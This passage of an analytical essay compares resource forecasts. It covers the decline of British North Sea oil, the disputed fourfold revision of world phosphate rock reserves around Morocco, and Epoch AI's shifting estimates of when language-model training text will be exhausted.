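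New discoveries and growth in known fields raised Britain's estimated ultimate recovery from 2,578 million tons in 1990 to 4,205 million in 2010. The estimate has hardly grown since.

One reason is that offshore companies start with better estimates, an explanation Tennyson also gave for California's offshore fields. A company must choose a platform's size before it produces any oil, so it first maps the field with seismic surveys, which record sound waves reflected by the rock, and drills test wells. The company then has less to learn about the field later.

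From the start, offshore operators also use some of the methods that produced reserve growth onshore. Thompson and colleagues note that these operators may inject water or gas as soon as production begins, because their costs are high. The first estimate then already includes the extra oil. At the end of 2014 the government counted 82 million tons of possible reserves from enhanced recovery, the group of methods that includes steam injection. That was about 2% of Britain's estimated ultimate recovery, whereas steam injection multiplied the estimate for Kern River several times.

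High running costs also limit how long a field can keep producing. Suppose a platform costs $140 million a year to run, and its output starts at 4 million barrels a year and falls by 10% annually. At $70 a barrel, the owner breaks even at 2 million barrels a year, so the field stays profitable for seven years and yields 21 million barrels. At $50 a barrel, the break-even output rises to 2.8 million barrels, so the field closes after four years and yields 14 million. An onshore owner can cut costs by closing the worst wells one at a time, but closing some of a platform's wells saves little because they share most of its costs.

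Evidence from the Gulf of Mexico supports the link between reserve growth and costs. Forbes and Zampelli, cited by Thompson and colleagues, found that reserves grew less in deeper water, where operating costs are higher, and more when gas prices were high.

Newer technology has helped British companies extract oil faster, but not necessarily extract more of it. According to the UK government (2012), this faster extraction made fields developed after 1994 decline more steeply than older ones. The post-1994 fields supplied 68% of the country's oil in 2011.

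### Geology, taxes and prices

In 2014, the EIA attributed the decline mainly to the maturity of Britain's fields and poor prospects for large new discoveries. It also thought recent tax increases would make the fields less attractive. The Energy and Climate Intelligence Unit, a British research group, emphasises depletion more. Its *Around 90% of UK North Sea oil and gas ‘already drained dry’* (2026) estimates that new drilling could add just 1–2% to the total extracted by 2050.

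The industry blames policy for much of the recent fall. In 2022 the government introduced a windfall tax, the Energy Profits Levy, and later increases brought the headline tax rate on oil and gas profits to 78%, as The Star's *UK capable of nearly doubling oil, gas output with reforms* (2026) reports. The governing Labour Party also promised in 2024 to issue no new exploration licenses. Enerdata's *The UK moves to legally ban new North Sea oil and gas licences* (2026) describes a bill that would ban new licenses while letting companies keep producing in areas they already hold.

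The consultancy Westwood estimated that companies could still recover 7.5 billion barrels of oil equivalent, twice the government's figure of 3.75 billion (Energy Market Price, 2025). The trade body Offshore Energies UK, which cited Westwood's estimate, distinguishes natural decline from decline that policy has accelerated. It rejects the idea that falling gas output is an unavoidable result of geology (Offshore Engineer, *UK Trade Body Challenges Government View on North Sea Gas Decline*, 2026).

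By the end of 2024 Britain had produced 47.7 billion barrels of oil equivalent, which was 93% of what it will ever produce on the government's estimate and 86% on Westwood's. Westwood's estimate of what is left to produce is therefore about twice the government's. That difference matters a great deal for future output, but on either estimate too little remains for production to return to its 1999 level.

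Recent policy cannot explain most of the decline, which happened earlier. The UK government's *DUKES 2013 Annex F* (2013) records that output had fallen to 33% of its peak by 2012, ten years before the levy. Low prices also cannot explain why output halved in the 2000s, when oil became much more expensive.

Prices and taxes probably had more effect on additions. Oil & Gas Journal's *UKCS reserves to sustain production for at least 20 years* notes that Britain's estimated ultimate recovery stopped rising after oil prices fell in mid-2014. The change of definition in 2015 also reduced the estimate. Additions did not revive when energy prices jumped in 2022, but the new levy took part of companies' gain, so it is hard to tell how they would have responded to the higher price alone.

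Companies have also found oil and gas that they have not developed. The NSTA's central estimate of these contingent resources is 6.2 billion barrels of oil equivalent, more than twice the country's 2P reserves. Lower taxes might move some of these resources into reserves. But about 2 billion barrels are in 360 discoveries outside licensed areas, an average of less than 6 million barrels each. Fields that small are usually worth developing only near a platform or pipeline, and operators are closing those as the old fields run down.

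A ban on new licenses would mainly affect undiscovered oil and gas. The regulator expects 4.6 billion barrels from mapped but undrilled prospects, and about two-thirds of that lies outside existing licenses.

### Indicators that gave warning

New discoveries fell far behind production long before the peak. In December 1985, a minister told Parliament that companies had discovered 80 million tons of oil in five years and produced 514 million (Hansard, 1985). Asked whether reserves would run out fast, the minister said they would not, because the estimate left out possible reserves and much larger amounts still to be found. The minister was right for the next fourteen years, until production peaked in 1999. The official estimate of total recoverable oil in 1985 was 2,000 million tons, and Britain has produced about 2,700 million since 1990 alone.

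Additions to reserves, which include growth in known fields, were a better-timed signal of the peak. In 1992 companies added 230 million tons and produced 94 million. The government cited those figures in Hansard (1994) when it warned that reserves did not indicate how long the oil would last. But from about 1994, five years before the peak, 2P (proved plus probable) reserves began to fall while output was still rising. In the United States, additions did not signal the 1970 peak, because they were well above production in the five years up to it.

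Annual figures can mislead because the approval of a few fields can change the result. For oil and gas together, companies replaced 13% of production in 2016 and slightly more than 100% in 2018, according to OGA (2019), published by the regulator now called the NSTA. The share was 59% in 2023, according to the NSTA's *UK reserves and resources report as at end 2023*, and −14% in 2024. Over the ten years from the end of 2015, after the definition changed, to the end of 2025, companies added about 90 million tons of oil to reserves and produced 433 million, so they replaced only about a fifth.

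New fields had also become much smaller. The UK government's *Annex F* gives an average size of 7.4 million tons of oil equivalent for fields that started production in 2016, and the next edition gives 6.3 million. The threshold for the large fields that grew by half was 500 million barrels, or about 67 million tons.

Official estimates of how long production could continue were slower to reflect these trends. In 2020 the regulator still thought reserves could sustain production for 20 years or more, although companies had replaced only 45% of the previous year's output (NSTA, 2020). A year later, after reserves had fallen sharply, it thought they could sustain production until 2030 (NSTA, 2021).

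Companies drilled only four exploration wells in 2024 and found less than 100 million barrels of oil equivalent, under a quarter of that year's production. Offshore Magazine's *Well interventions help revive 16 MMbbl from reinstated UK North Sea wells* (2026) reports a forecast of perhaps five exploration and appraisal wells in 2026 and 15 in 2028. With so few wells, low discovery totals partly reflect companies' reluctance to explore. They are therefore weaker evidence about the geology than the same totals would have been in the 1980s.

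## Phosphate rock and the fourfold revision of 2010–2011

British oil reserves shrank over three decades because companies added less than they extracted. World reserves of phosphate rock, the raw material for phosphate fertilizer, quadrupled in a single year. As Edixhoven, Gupta and Savenije recount in *Recent revisions of phosphate rock reserves and resources* (2014), the U.S. Geological Survey put them at 16 billion metric tons in 2010 and at 65 billion in 2011. The world produced 158 million tons in 2009 and 178.5 million in 2010, so the reserves-to-production ratio went from 101 years to 364. (The Breakthrough Institute's *We’re Not Running Out of Fertilizer* gives the new ratio as about 370.)

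About 90% of the increase was in Morocco and Western Sahara, which Morocco occupies. Reserves there rose from 5.7 billion tons to 50 billion. The new figure came from older publications, not a new drilling campaign.

Plants need phosphorus for photosynthesis and growth, and crops that lack it mature late and yield less. Fertilizer makers treat phosphate rock with sulfuric acid to turn its phosphorus into a form that plants can absorb. According to Argus Media's *Phosphate Rock Resources & Reserves* (2023), an assessment for the fertilizer industry, agriculture consumed 49 million tons of phosphorus pentoxide in 2020, the compound the industry uses to measure phosphate content. Manufacturers can take nitrogen, another main plant nutrient, from the air, and seawater holds a practically unlimited amount of potassium. Scholz and Wellmer (2016), in their *Comment on* the paper by Edixhoven and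 colleagues, point out that phosphorus has no comparable source and no substitute as a fertilizer.

People have worried about the supply of phosphate rock for more than a century. Van Kauwenbergh (2010), in *World Phosphate Rock Reserves and Resources*, reports that American conservationists wanted to ban exports in the early 1900s. In 1971 a workshop in Chicago concluded that known world reserves might last 90 to 130 years. Nearly forty years later, the reserves-to-production ratio was still 101 years.

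### The peak phosphorus forecasts

Patrick Déry and Bart Anderson introduced the term "peak phosphorus" in 2007. They applied Hubbert's bell-shaped curve to past production from the United States and from Nauru, a Pacific island with deposits of guano, and put the peak in 1989. World output had reached a high in 1987–1988 and then fallen, so the date looked plausible in 2007. By 2008, however, output had returned to a high of more than 160 million tons, and it has since risen by half.

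A curve fitted only to past production can badly underestimate what is left. Scholz and Wellmer report that fitting one to world production gives an ultimate total of 16 billion tons, about half of it already mined. The remaining 8 billion would be only half of the reserves the Survey listed even before the revision.

In 2009, Dana Cordell, Jan-Olof Drangert and Stuart White made the most influential forecast. They fitted a bell curve to a fixed stock and concluded that production would peak in 2033, at 29 million tons of phosphorus a year, or about 220 million tons of rock. According to Scholz and Wellmer, the stock was the Survey's 2008 reserve figure of 15 billion tons.

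The forecast depended almost entirely on the Survey's reserve figure, because a symmetrical curve peaks when producers have extracted half of the ultimate total. If the world had already mined about 7 billion tons and had 15 billion left, the total would be 22 billion and the peak would come at 11 billion, after another 4 billion tons. At 160 to 220 million tons a year, that would take a little over twenty years. With reserves of 65 billion tons, the peak would be 29 billion tons away, or more than 130 years at 220 million tons a year.

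Output has already passed the maximum predicted for 2033. In *Phosphate Rock*, the Survey's latest annual summary, Jasinski (2026) estimates that the world produced 250 million tons in 2025, 14% more than that maximum.

### How the new figure was made

Steven Van Kauwenbergh, a geologist at the International Fertilizer Development Center (IFDC) in Alabama, wrote the report that led to the revision. The US government's aid agency paid for the report. Van Kauwenbergh worked mainly from published documents, used no confidential data and called the result preliminary. A fuller study with mining companies and governments was supposed to follow.

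For Morocco, Van Kauwenbergh started from ore volumes in a 1998 article by A. Gharbi and took further details from a 1989 account by OCP, Morocco's national phosphate company. The calculation converts ore into concentrate, the product that mines sell after removing much of the waste rock:

concentrate = ore volume × 2 tons per cubic meter × 95% ÷ tons of ore per ton of concentrate

The 95% is the share of the ore that Van Kauwenbergh assumed miners would recover. The last number depends on the bed. Some beds need only washing and screening, and yield a ton of concentrate from 1.7 or 1.8 tons of ore. Others need flotation, which separates minerals with chemicals and air bubbles, and there a ton of concentrate takes 3.3 tons of ore. To divide each field between the two kinds of ore, Van Kauwenbergh used the thickness of the beds in published cross-sections:

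| Field | Ore volume (billion cubic meters) | Ore (billion tons) | Share that needs no flotation | Concentrate (billion tons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khouribga | 37.4 | 74.7 | 36% | 28 |
| Gantour | 30.8 | 61.5 | 30% | 22 |
| Bou Craa (Western Sahara) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 100% | 1.1 |

For Khouribga, Van Kauwenbergh started with 95% of 74.7 billion tons of ore, or 71 billion. The easier beds hold 36% of that, or 25.6 billion tons, which makes 14.2 billion tons of concentrate at 1.8 tons of ore per ton of concentrate. The other 45.4 billion tons make 13.8 billion at a ratio of 3.3. Subtracting the 0.38 billion tons that OCP had produced since 1985 leaves 27.6 billion, which he rounded to 28. The three fields together come to 51 billion tons. A fourth field, Meskala, had no mine, so he counted its ore only as a resource.

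Several of these numbers are rough. The ratio of 3.3, for example, is an average for similar ores that mines treat by flotation. The recovery rate also looks high, since an industry survey in 2009–2010 found that mines recovered 82% of their ore on average. But using 82% still gives about 44 billion tons.

It matters much more whether anyone could mine all this ore at a profit. Van Kauwenbergh wrote that there were "practically no data" in the general literature on current production costs, or on whether reported reserves were economic to produce. The Survey nevertheless adopted almost the same figure for Morocco the next year, citing the IFDC report and information from the Moroccan producer. The Global Phosphorus Research Initiative's *GPRI Statement on Global Phosphorus Scarcity* (2010) welcomed the news of larger reserves but noted that the study relied on secondary data.

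### The larger figure already in the tables

The Survey had long published a reserve base of 21 billion tons for Morocco alongside the 5.7 billion tons of reserves. The reserve base covered well-explored deposits that met minimum standards for grade, thickness and depth, whether or not they were profitable at the time. The 21 billion figure was in the Survey's tables from at least 1996 until 2009. OCP put the country's reserves at about 20 billion tons in 1994 and again in 2007.

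The choice of column made as much difference to the world ratio as most of the later revision:

| Stock | Size (billion tons) | Annual output (million tons) | Ratio (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserves, 2009 table | 15 | 167 | 90 |
| Reserve base, 2009 table | 47 | 167 | 281 |
| Reserves, 2010 table | 16 | 158 | 101 |
| Reserves, 2011 table | 65 | 178.5 | 364 |
| Reserves, 2026 table | 73 | 250 | 292 |

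The US Bureau of Mines had also published a large estimate in 1988, of 36.6 billion tons of recoverable phosphate rock worldwide in 1985, counting deposits that companies could mine and process with the technology of the time. A forecaster who read only the reserves column in 2009 would have missed these estimates.

Phosphate prices were a good reason for the Survey to raise its reserve estimates. Its original cost limits were $40 a ton for reserves and $100 a ton for the reserve base. Van Kauwenbergh thought that the price of phosphate rock might have settled at $80 to $110 a ton by 2010, and that the limits were 15 to 20 years out of date. At those prices, much of the reserve base could probably be mined at a profit. That would justify an estimate of roughly 20 billion tons for Morocco, but 50 billion needs further evidence.

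The Survey could no longer update the reserve base because the Bureau of Mines, which had supplied the cost models, had closed. Scholz and Wellmer regret the loss of this category, which they consider the best for judging future supply.

### Ore counted as concentrate

Edixhoven and colleagues found that the Survey's tables mixed tonnages of ore with tonnages of concentrate. This distorts the reserves-to-production ratio, because statisticians report output as concentrate. In South Africa the producer listed about 1,600 million tons of ore, and the Survey listed reserves of 1,500 million tons. Van Kauwenbergh calculated that the ore would make only 230 million tons of concentrate. At the 2009 output of 2.3 million tons, the ratio is 652 years with the Survey's figure and 100 years with Van Kauwenbergh's.

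Researchers made further errors when they combined the figures. In 2012 David Vaccari and Nikolay Strigul argued that phosphate resources would last two thousand years beyond the reserves, a claim Greenpeace repeated in a special report. Edixhoven and colleagues concluded that Vaccari and Strigul had apparently added the IFDC's 60 billion tons of reserves to its 290 billion tons of resources and divided the sum by annual output. But the resources already included the reserves, and most of the 350 billion tons was unprocessed ore.

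Scholz and Wellmer accepted the criticism and tested how much it mattered. They knew that the Moroccan and US figures in the Survey's 2014 total of 67 billion tons were for concentrate. They assumed that nearly all the rest was ore with a low phosphate content, and that 2.3 tons of it would make a ton of concentrate. With a few smaller corrections, the world total fell by 14% to 57.5 billion tons.

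The effect is small for the world total, which Morocco dominates, but large for other countries. Outside Morocco, reserves fall from 17 billion tons to 7.5 billion, and the reserves-to-production ratio drops from about 99 years to 44, using Scholz and Wellmer's round figures for output. This is a worst case, but these countries produce most of the world's phosphate.

The recount also leaves Morocco's 50 billion tons untouched, and that figure was the main subject of the dispute.

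### Does Morocco's phosphate count as reserves?

Edixhoven and colleagues argue that the IFDC report turned resources into reserves by relabelling them. Gharbi called the deposits reserves in the 1998 article, but Gharbi and a co-author had called them resources two years earlier. OCP had also called them resources in its annual accounts. In 2006, Van Kauwenbergh described Gharbi's wording as "a rather loose use" of the term "reserves" and suggested that "resources" would have been correct. The 2010 report does not explain the change of view.

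Morocco's reserves are also unusually large relative to its resources. In the same report, the United States has resources of 49 billion tons and reserves of 1.8 billion, whereas in three of Morocco's four fields all the ore in the resource estimate is counted as reserves.

The best evidence against the figure is the distance between drill holes. American guidelines for similar phosphate beds require holes no more than half a mile (800 meters) apart before a deposit can count as indicated, the minimum for reserves. OCP's accounts for 2000 show that 55% of Morocco's ore was estimated from holes more than 2,000 meters apart, and 35%, or 29.6 billion cubic meters, from holes less than 1,000 meters apart. At the average yield in Van Kauwenbergh's calculation, that better-explored 35% alone would give about 22 billion tons of concentrate, close to the old reserve base and to OCP's own figure,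 although it may include some ore at Meskala.

Scholz and Wellmer reply that a fixed distance between drill holes is unrealistic. Morocco's phosphate plateaus cover more than 10,000 square kilometers, so a half-mile grid would take over 15,000 holes, and OCP has no reason to pay for them when it already has enough ore for centuries. They add that phosphate lies in broad beds, which geologists can trace farther from a drill hole than lens-shaped deposits of copper or zinc. Australian guidelines for coal, which also lies in beds, no longer recommend a spacing and leave the judgment to an experienced geologist.

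This is a fair objection to applying the American rule strictly. But the greatest distance over which they cite a link between ore grades in a phosphate deposit is 700 meters, which gives little support to estimates from holes more than 2,000 meters apart.

They also dispute the claim that the estimate is based only on Gharbi. The IFDC told them that it had also used several earlier publications and its own 35 years of research. Those sources support the view that Morocco's deposits are enormous, but the volumes in the calculation are Gharbi's, and a large volume of ore does not show that mining it would be profitable.

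On profitability, Scholz and Wellmer cite a private communication from OCP that it had roughly estimated production costs for far more than 50 billion tons. If those estimates are sound, they would answer the criticism, but outsiders cannot check them from the published paper. Scholz had also led a phosphorus research project jointly with the IFDC, so he was not a wholly detached observer.

Scholz and Wellmer argue that the world could afford to mine much poorer ore. The average person accounted for about 30 kilograms of phosphate rock a year, which cost $6 at the 2012 price of $200 a ton. A tenfold price increase would raise that to $60, when the average person's energy cost about $700. After prices tripled around 2008, Australia's estimate of its economic phosphate resources rose ninefold. Scholz and Wellmer acknowledge that higher prices might make access to phosphorus more unequal.

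Their most important argument is that phosphate reserves, like oil reserves, are a working inventory that companies normally prove up to 50 years ahead, and in special cases up to 100. Cordell and her co-authors were therefore wrong to treat them as all the phosphate left to mine. This objection holds whether Morocco has 5.7 billion tons of reserves or 50 billion.

But it also makes the new figure harder to defend as a reserve. Scholz and Wellmer put Morocco's output at 28 million tons a year. At that rate, 50 billion tons would last nearly 1,800 years, and the old figure of 5.7 billion tons would have lasted about two centuries. Both periods are far longer than a company's planning period, and the larger figure looks more like a national inventory of ore.

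Edixhoven and colleagues therefore make the better case on classification. The published evidence supports counting roughly 20 billion tons as reserves and the other 30 billion as resources that OCP may well be able to mine. With 22 billion tons for Morocco, the world ratio in 2011 would have been about 207 years instead of 364. Scholz and Wellmer are right that neither number is a date of exhaustion, and that phosphate in the ground will not run short soon.

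### Iraq and other restatements

Iraq first appeared in the Survey's phosphate table in 2012, with reserves of 5.8 billion tons, more than China and the United States together. The Survey presented the deposits as a discovery, although geologists had reported most of the ore decades earlier. A year later it rechecked the classification and cut the entry by 93%, to 430 million tons, the ore reserve of the country's only working mine.

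Scholz and Wellmer explain that Iraq had used the Russian classification system, which has different categories. When the Survey reviewed the fields, only some met its own standard for reserves, so it moved the rest to resources. The correction removed the equivalent of about 25 years of world output from reserves, although the ore had not changed.

Other countries' figures have also changed abruptly. China's reserves rose by 5.6 billion tons in the early 2000s, when its government supplied official data to the Survey, and later fell. In 2011 the Survey raised Syria's reserves from 100 million tons to 1,800 million, roughly the amount of ore the Syrian producer had listed as a resource. Syria's figure in the 2026 table is 250 million. Algeria's reserves rose from 125 million tons to 2,200 million at about the same time as Syria's and have stayed there.

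An unchanged reserve figure is less reason to doubt Morocco's estimate than it was for the OPEC countries whose declared oil reserves hardly changed. Morocco has mined less than 1 billion tons of phosphate rock since 2011, so subtracting that amount would still leave about 50 billion tons.

### Newer estimates

Argus Media made a new assessment in 2023 for the International Fertilizer Association. Its analysts reviewed recent publications and national statistics and surveyed mining companies. Six producers, including OCP, paid for the work. It arrived at the following world totals, in billions of tons:

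| Category | Central estimate | Range | Central estimate as concentrate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | 342 | 270–420 | not given |
| Reserve base, present technology | 189 | 148–211 | 97 |
| Economic reserves | 83 | 52–92 | 63 |

The central estimate for reserves is close to the IFDC's 60 billion tons of concentrate. But the range for Africa, which holds most of the reserves, runs from 29 to 62 billion tons, so the uncertainty about Morocco remains. The resource estimate excludes another 100 to 200 billion tons that may lie in unexplored parts of the Moroccan fields. Some of that rock is up to 400 meters deep and geologically disturbed.

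Argus Media expects the reserve base to last 346 years, or between 222 and 458 years under other assumptions about supply and demand. In its central case, production rises by more than a third from its 2021 level by 2050 and then stays constant. Electric-car batteries that contain phosphate could add about 7.5% to demand in 2050.

Faster growth shortens these lifetimes considerably. Arno Rosemarin and colleagues calculated in 2011 how long 65 billion tons of concentrate would last. Growth in population alone gave 261 years. Adding a large expansion of African farming gave 215, and supplying a tenth of the world's energy from biofuels, without recycling their phosphorus, gave 137. (The original paper printed 172, 126 and 48 years, because its authors had mistakenly started the count in 2100.)

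Forecasts of the peak have spread out since the revision. Argus Media lists three from 2011 to 2013:

| Forecast | Peak year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Cordell and White (2011) | 2070 | 2051–2092 |
| Mohr and Evans (2013) | 2027 | 2011–2118 |
| Walan (2013) | 2084 | 2030–2131 |

Cordell's own estimate of the peak date moved by 37 years in two years. The range in the second row spans more than a century, so its central date is almost useless for planning. Michael Mew, a phosphate consultant, questioned whether the bell curve suits phosphate at all. Because farmers have no substitute for phosphate, he expected production to level off with population and food demand rather than fall after a peak.

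The Survey's 2026 summary lists world reserves of 73 billion tons and resources of more than 300 billion, and reports no imminent shortage. Reserves have risen by 12% since 2011, but output has risen by 40%, so the ratio has fallen to 292 years. It varies enormously between countries:

| 2025 | Reserves (billion tons) | Output (million tons) | R/P (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morocco | 50 | 36 | 1,389 |
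| China | 3.4 | 110 | 31 |
| Russia | 2.4 | 14 | 171 |
| United States | 1.0 | 20 | 50 |
| World without Morocco | 23 | 214 | 107 |

Morocco has 68% of the reserves but produces 14% of the rock, while China produces 44% from less than 5% of the reserves. China's reserves equal 31 years of its production, which may be a normal inventory for its mining companies. But if they do not keep adding to it, the world will depend much more on Morocco long before the global ratio falls low enough to cause concern.

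American phosphate rock output has fallen by about a quarter since 2009, and Jasinski reports that Florida's producers face shrinking reserves and poorer rock. Imports, nearly all from Peru, have increased. The American reserves-to-production ratio rose from 40 years to 50 over the same period because production fell faster than reserves.

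## Epoch AI's dates for running out of training text

World phosphate reserves quadrupled after one report reassessed deposits that geologists already knew about. A similar reassessment has delayed the date when AI developers are expected to run out of text. In 2022, researchers at Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks trends in AI, forecast that the largest language models would be using all the available high-quality text by about 2024. Two years later they changed the date to 2028, mainly because their estimate of the supply had grown about thirtyfold.

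Developers measure training text in tokens, the units a language model reads, which average about 0.8 of an English word. The supply of text is finite, but training leaves it intact, so any number of later models can learn from the same pages. In this respect text differs from gold, although Tamay Besiroglu, one of the forecasters, compared companies' use of it to a gold rush that depletes a finite resource (Fortune, 2024).

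The exhaustion date is therefore the year when the largest training dataset would equal the stock of usable text. After that, developers could still train new models on the whole stock, but their datasets could grow only as fast as people wrote new text, unless they used other kinds of data.

This makes the arithmetic different from that of oil. If the stock is 300 trillion tokens and the largest dataset is 10 trillion, dividing one by the other gives 30, but this is not a number of years. An oil field runs dry even if production stays level, whereas a dataset that stays at 10 trillion tokens never reaches 300 trillion. The time until the two are equal, the data runway, depends on how fast datasets grow:

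data runway = log(stock ÷ largest dataset) ÷ log(annual growth factor)

If datasets grow 2.4 times larger each year, the runway in this example is log 30 ÷ log 2.4, or 3.9 years. (The formula treats the stock as fixed. Over a few years its growth makes little difference.)

### The 2022 forecast

Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of ML data?*, projected the growth of datasets in two ways. One extended the past trend, and the other estimated how much data developers would need to make good use of the computing power they were likely to have. The two methods gave these dates, with 90% ranges in brackets:

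| Stock | From past dataset growth | From projected computing power |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality text | 2024 (2023–2025) | 2024 (2023–2025) |
| Low-quality text | 2032 (2028–2039) | 2040 (2034–2048) |
| Images | 2046 (2037–2062) | 2038 (2032–2049) |

High-quality text meant the kind that developers commonly used to train language models, roughly half from the web and half from collections such as books and scientific papers. The researchers estimated that low-quality text would run out between 2030 and 2050.

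Epoch AI's researchers called their assumptions "unrealistic", because the dates would hold only if past trends continued and nobody found much better ways to learn from limited data. They put the chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040 at about 20%, the geometric mean of estimates from some of Epoch AI's staff. In 2023, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave a 10% chance that scaling would stagnate for lack of data.

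### How much text there is

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, replaced the 2022 estimate with a new model of the stock. It starts with all the text on the indexed web, the part that search engines cover:

raw stock = web pages × bytes of text per page × tokens per byte

The researchers used Google's index as a proxy for the number of pages, and estimated that it held 250 billion. For the length of a page they used Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, where the average page had about 7,000 bytes of plain text. A token takes up about four bytes, so the central values multiply to

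250 billion × 7,000 ÷ 4 = 438 trillion tokens

Villalobos and colleagues give a median of 510 trillion tokens for the raw stock, with a 95% range of 130 to 2,100 trillion. They got these figures by simulating the whole range of each input, and the ranges are lopsided. The number of pages, for example, could be as low as 100 billion or as high as 1.2 trillion.

This stock's growth rate is hard to estimate. Google's index appeared to have stayed roughly the same size for a decade, even though people create new pages every day. The researchers allowed for growth of 0 to 10% a year. Even if the true rate were 20%, ten years of the extra growth would offset only about one year's growth in datasets.

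As a check, Epoch AI also estimated how much text internet users write. This gave 3,100 trillion tokens for the whole web, including pages search engines cannot reach, so Epoch AI treated this figure as an upper limit for the indexed web.

Two adjustments turn the raw stock into the effective stock. The first removes low-quality text. Villalobos and colleagues judged from other researchers' filtering experiments that developers could use between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text without making their models significantly worse. The second allows for training on the same text more than once, since several passes over a dataset can be as useful as new text two to five times its size.

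These adjustments give an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 to 1,000 trillion. For example, using values from within the two ranges, 20% of 510 trillion leaves about 100 trillion tokens of good text, and repeating that text in training makes it worth about 300 trillion. Two-thirds of the effective stock in this example is text that the model has already read. Like the size of oil reserves, the size of the stock depends on the methods people have for using it.

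### How fast datasets grow

For the other half of the forecast, Villalobos and colleagues again combined two projections. They first fitted a trend to the dataset sizes of about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024. Datasets had grown by 0.38 orders of magnitude a year, or a factor of 2.4, with a 95% range of about 1.9 to 3.0. The largest datasets in use contained around 10 trillion tokens.

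The second projection derives the dataset from the computing power. Training takes about six arithmetic operations for each token and each parameter, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Earlier research on scaling found that a given amount of computing power produces the best model when there are about 20 tokens per parameter. With C operations, N parameters and D tokens,

C = 6 × N × D and D = 20 × N, so D = √(20C ÷ 6)

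Because the formula scales text with the square root of computing power, a hundredfold increase in computing power requires only ten times as much text. Epoch AI finds that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown about five times a year since 2020. At that rate, the formula implies that datasets grow by √5, or about 2.2 times a year, which is close to the historical trend.

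The researchers gave the two projections equal weight and got a median exhaustion date of 2028, with an 80% range of 2026 to 2032. They expected the largest training runs in 2028 to use 5 × 10²⁸ operations. For a run of that size, the formula gives 408 trillion tokens, about what they expected the effective stock to be by then.

The simpler runway formula comes close to the same range. This table starts from 10 trillion tokens in June 2024 and leaves out any growth of the web:

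| Effective stock (trillion tokens) | Datasets grow 1.9 times a year | 2.4 times | 3.0 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2028 | 2027 | 2026 |
| 300 | 2029 | 2028 | 2027 |
| 1,000 | 2031 | 2029 | 2028 |

Nobody knows the stock of training text to within a factor of ten, but in each column that uncertainty moves the exhaustion date by only two to four years.

### Overtraining

The median of 2028 assumes that developers use the amount of text that gives the best model for their computing power. Many instead train a smaller model on more text, which researchers call overtraining. The smaller model performs somewhat worse for the same amount of training computation, but it is cheaper to run, which matters if millions of people will use it.

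If a developer overtrains by a factor of k, it uses k times as many tokens per parameter as the formula recommends. With computing power unchanged, the model has to be smaller, so the dataset grows only by √k. At 0.38 orders of magnitude a year, that brings the exhaustion date forward by log₁₀(√k) ÷ 0.38 years:

| Overtraining | Size of dataset | Date comes forward by | Date in Epoch AI's projection |
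|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | – | 2028 |
| 5 times | 2.2 times larger | 0.9 years | 2027 |
| 100 times | 10 times larger | 2.6 years | 2025 |

Meta overtrained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 by a factor of about 10, and the 8-billion version by a factor of nearly 100. Using a simple model of revenue and costs, Villalobos and colleagues found that overtraining by a factor of up to 100 could maximize a developer's profits. They still considered a factor of 5 reasonable for the largest models, because overtraining them is most expensive.

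That may have been too low. Patel and Han (2026) write in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that developers now overtrain leading models by up to 100 times. They attribute this partly to reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks by trial and error and must generate a lot of text during training. At that level of overtraining, Epoch AI's projection would have had developers using the whole stock in 2025.

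### Why the date moved from 2024 to 2028

The 2022 estimate of high-quality text was about 10 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues give two reasons for the increase. Other researchers had found that carefully filtered web text could produce better models than books and papers, which made the stock about five times larger. Experiments had also shown that models could read the same text several times with little loss, which multiplied it by another two to five:

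10 trillion × 5 × (2 to 5) = 100 to 250 trillion tokens

This is slightly below the central estimate of 300 trillion but well within its range.

How much time does a larger stock buy? By the runway formula, multiplying the stock by k delays the date by log₁₀(k) ÷ 0.38 years:

| Stock multiplied by | Delay |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 years |
| 4 | 1.6 years |
| 10 | 2.6 years |
| 30 | 3.9 years |
| 100 | 5.3 years |

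A thirtyfold increase in the stock, from 10 trillion to 300 trillion tokens, should delay the date by 3.9 years. The 2022 forecast put the date in the first half of 2024, so the delay moves it to 2028. This is only a check on the published dates, and Epoch AI did not calculate them this way. The check also ignores differences between the two forecasts, such as the 2022 stock covering only English text.

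Doubling the estimated stock of training text would postpone the date it runs out by less than ten months. Quadrupling it, as a revision did for phosphate reserves, would postpone the date by about a year and a half. In *The Limits to Growth*, doubling the known petroleum reserves would have added about 11 years at the projected growth in use.

The 2022 forecast was right about demand. It implied that the largest datasets would reach about 10 trillion tokens in 2024, and Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion that April. But the forecast underestimated supply, because developers had by then learned to use much more of the web. David White's 1919 estimate of American oil had failed for a similar reason. The forecast's 90% ranges for high-quality text, which ended in 2025, did not allow for a change in what counted as high-quality.

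None of the thirtyfold increase depended on people writing more. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, which is within a factor of ten of the amount in Common Crawl. Paying them would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

### Dataset sizes since 2024

Epoch AI keeps a table of training datasets up to August 2025. For 2026, DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report by a leading Chinese developer, gives 33 trillion tokens for the larger of two new models. The last column below shows how large the biggest dataset would have been if it had grown 2.4 times a year from Llama 3:

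| Model | Developer | Date | Dataset (trillion tokens) | Trend (trillion tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Meta | April 2024 | 15 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5 | Alibaba | September 2024 | 18 | 22 |
| Llama 4 | Meta | April 2025 | 30 | 35 |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | April 2025 | 36 | 37 |
| GLM 4.5 | Zhipu AI | August 2025 | 23 | 47 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 2026 | 33 | about 90 |

At least among these models, dataset sizes followed the trend for a year and then stopped growing. DeepSeek's datasets roughly doubled between the end of 2024 and 2026, also slower than the trend of 2.4 times a year.

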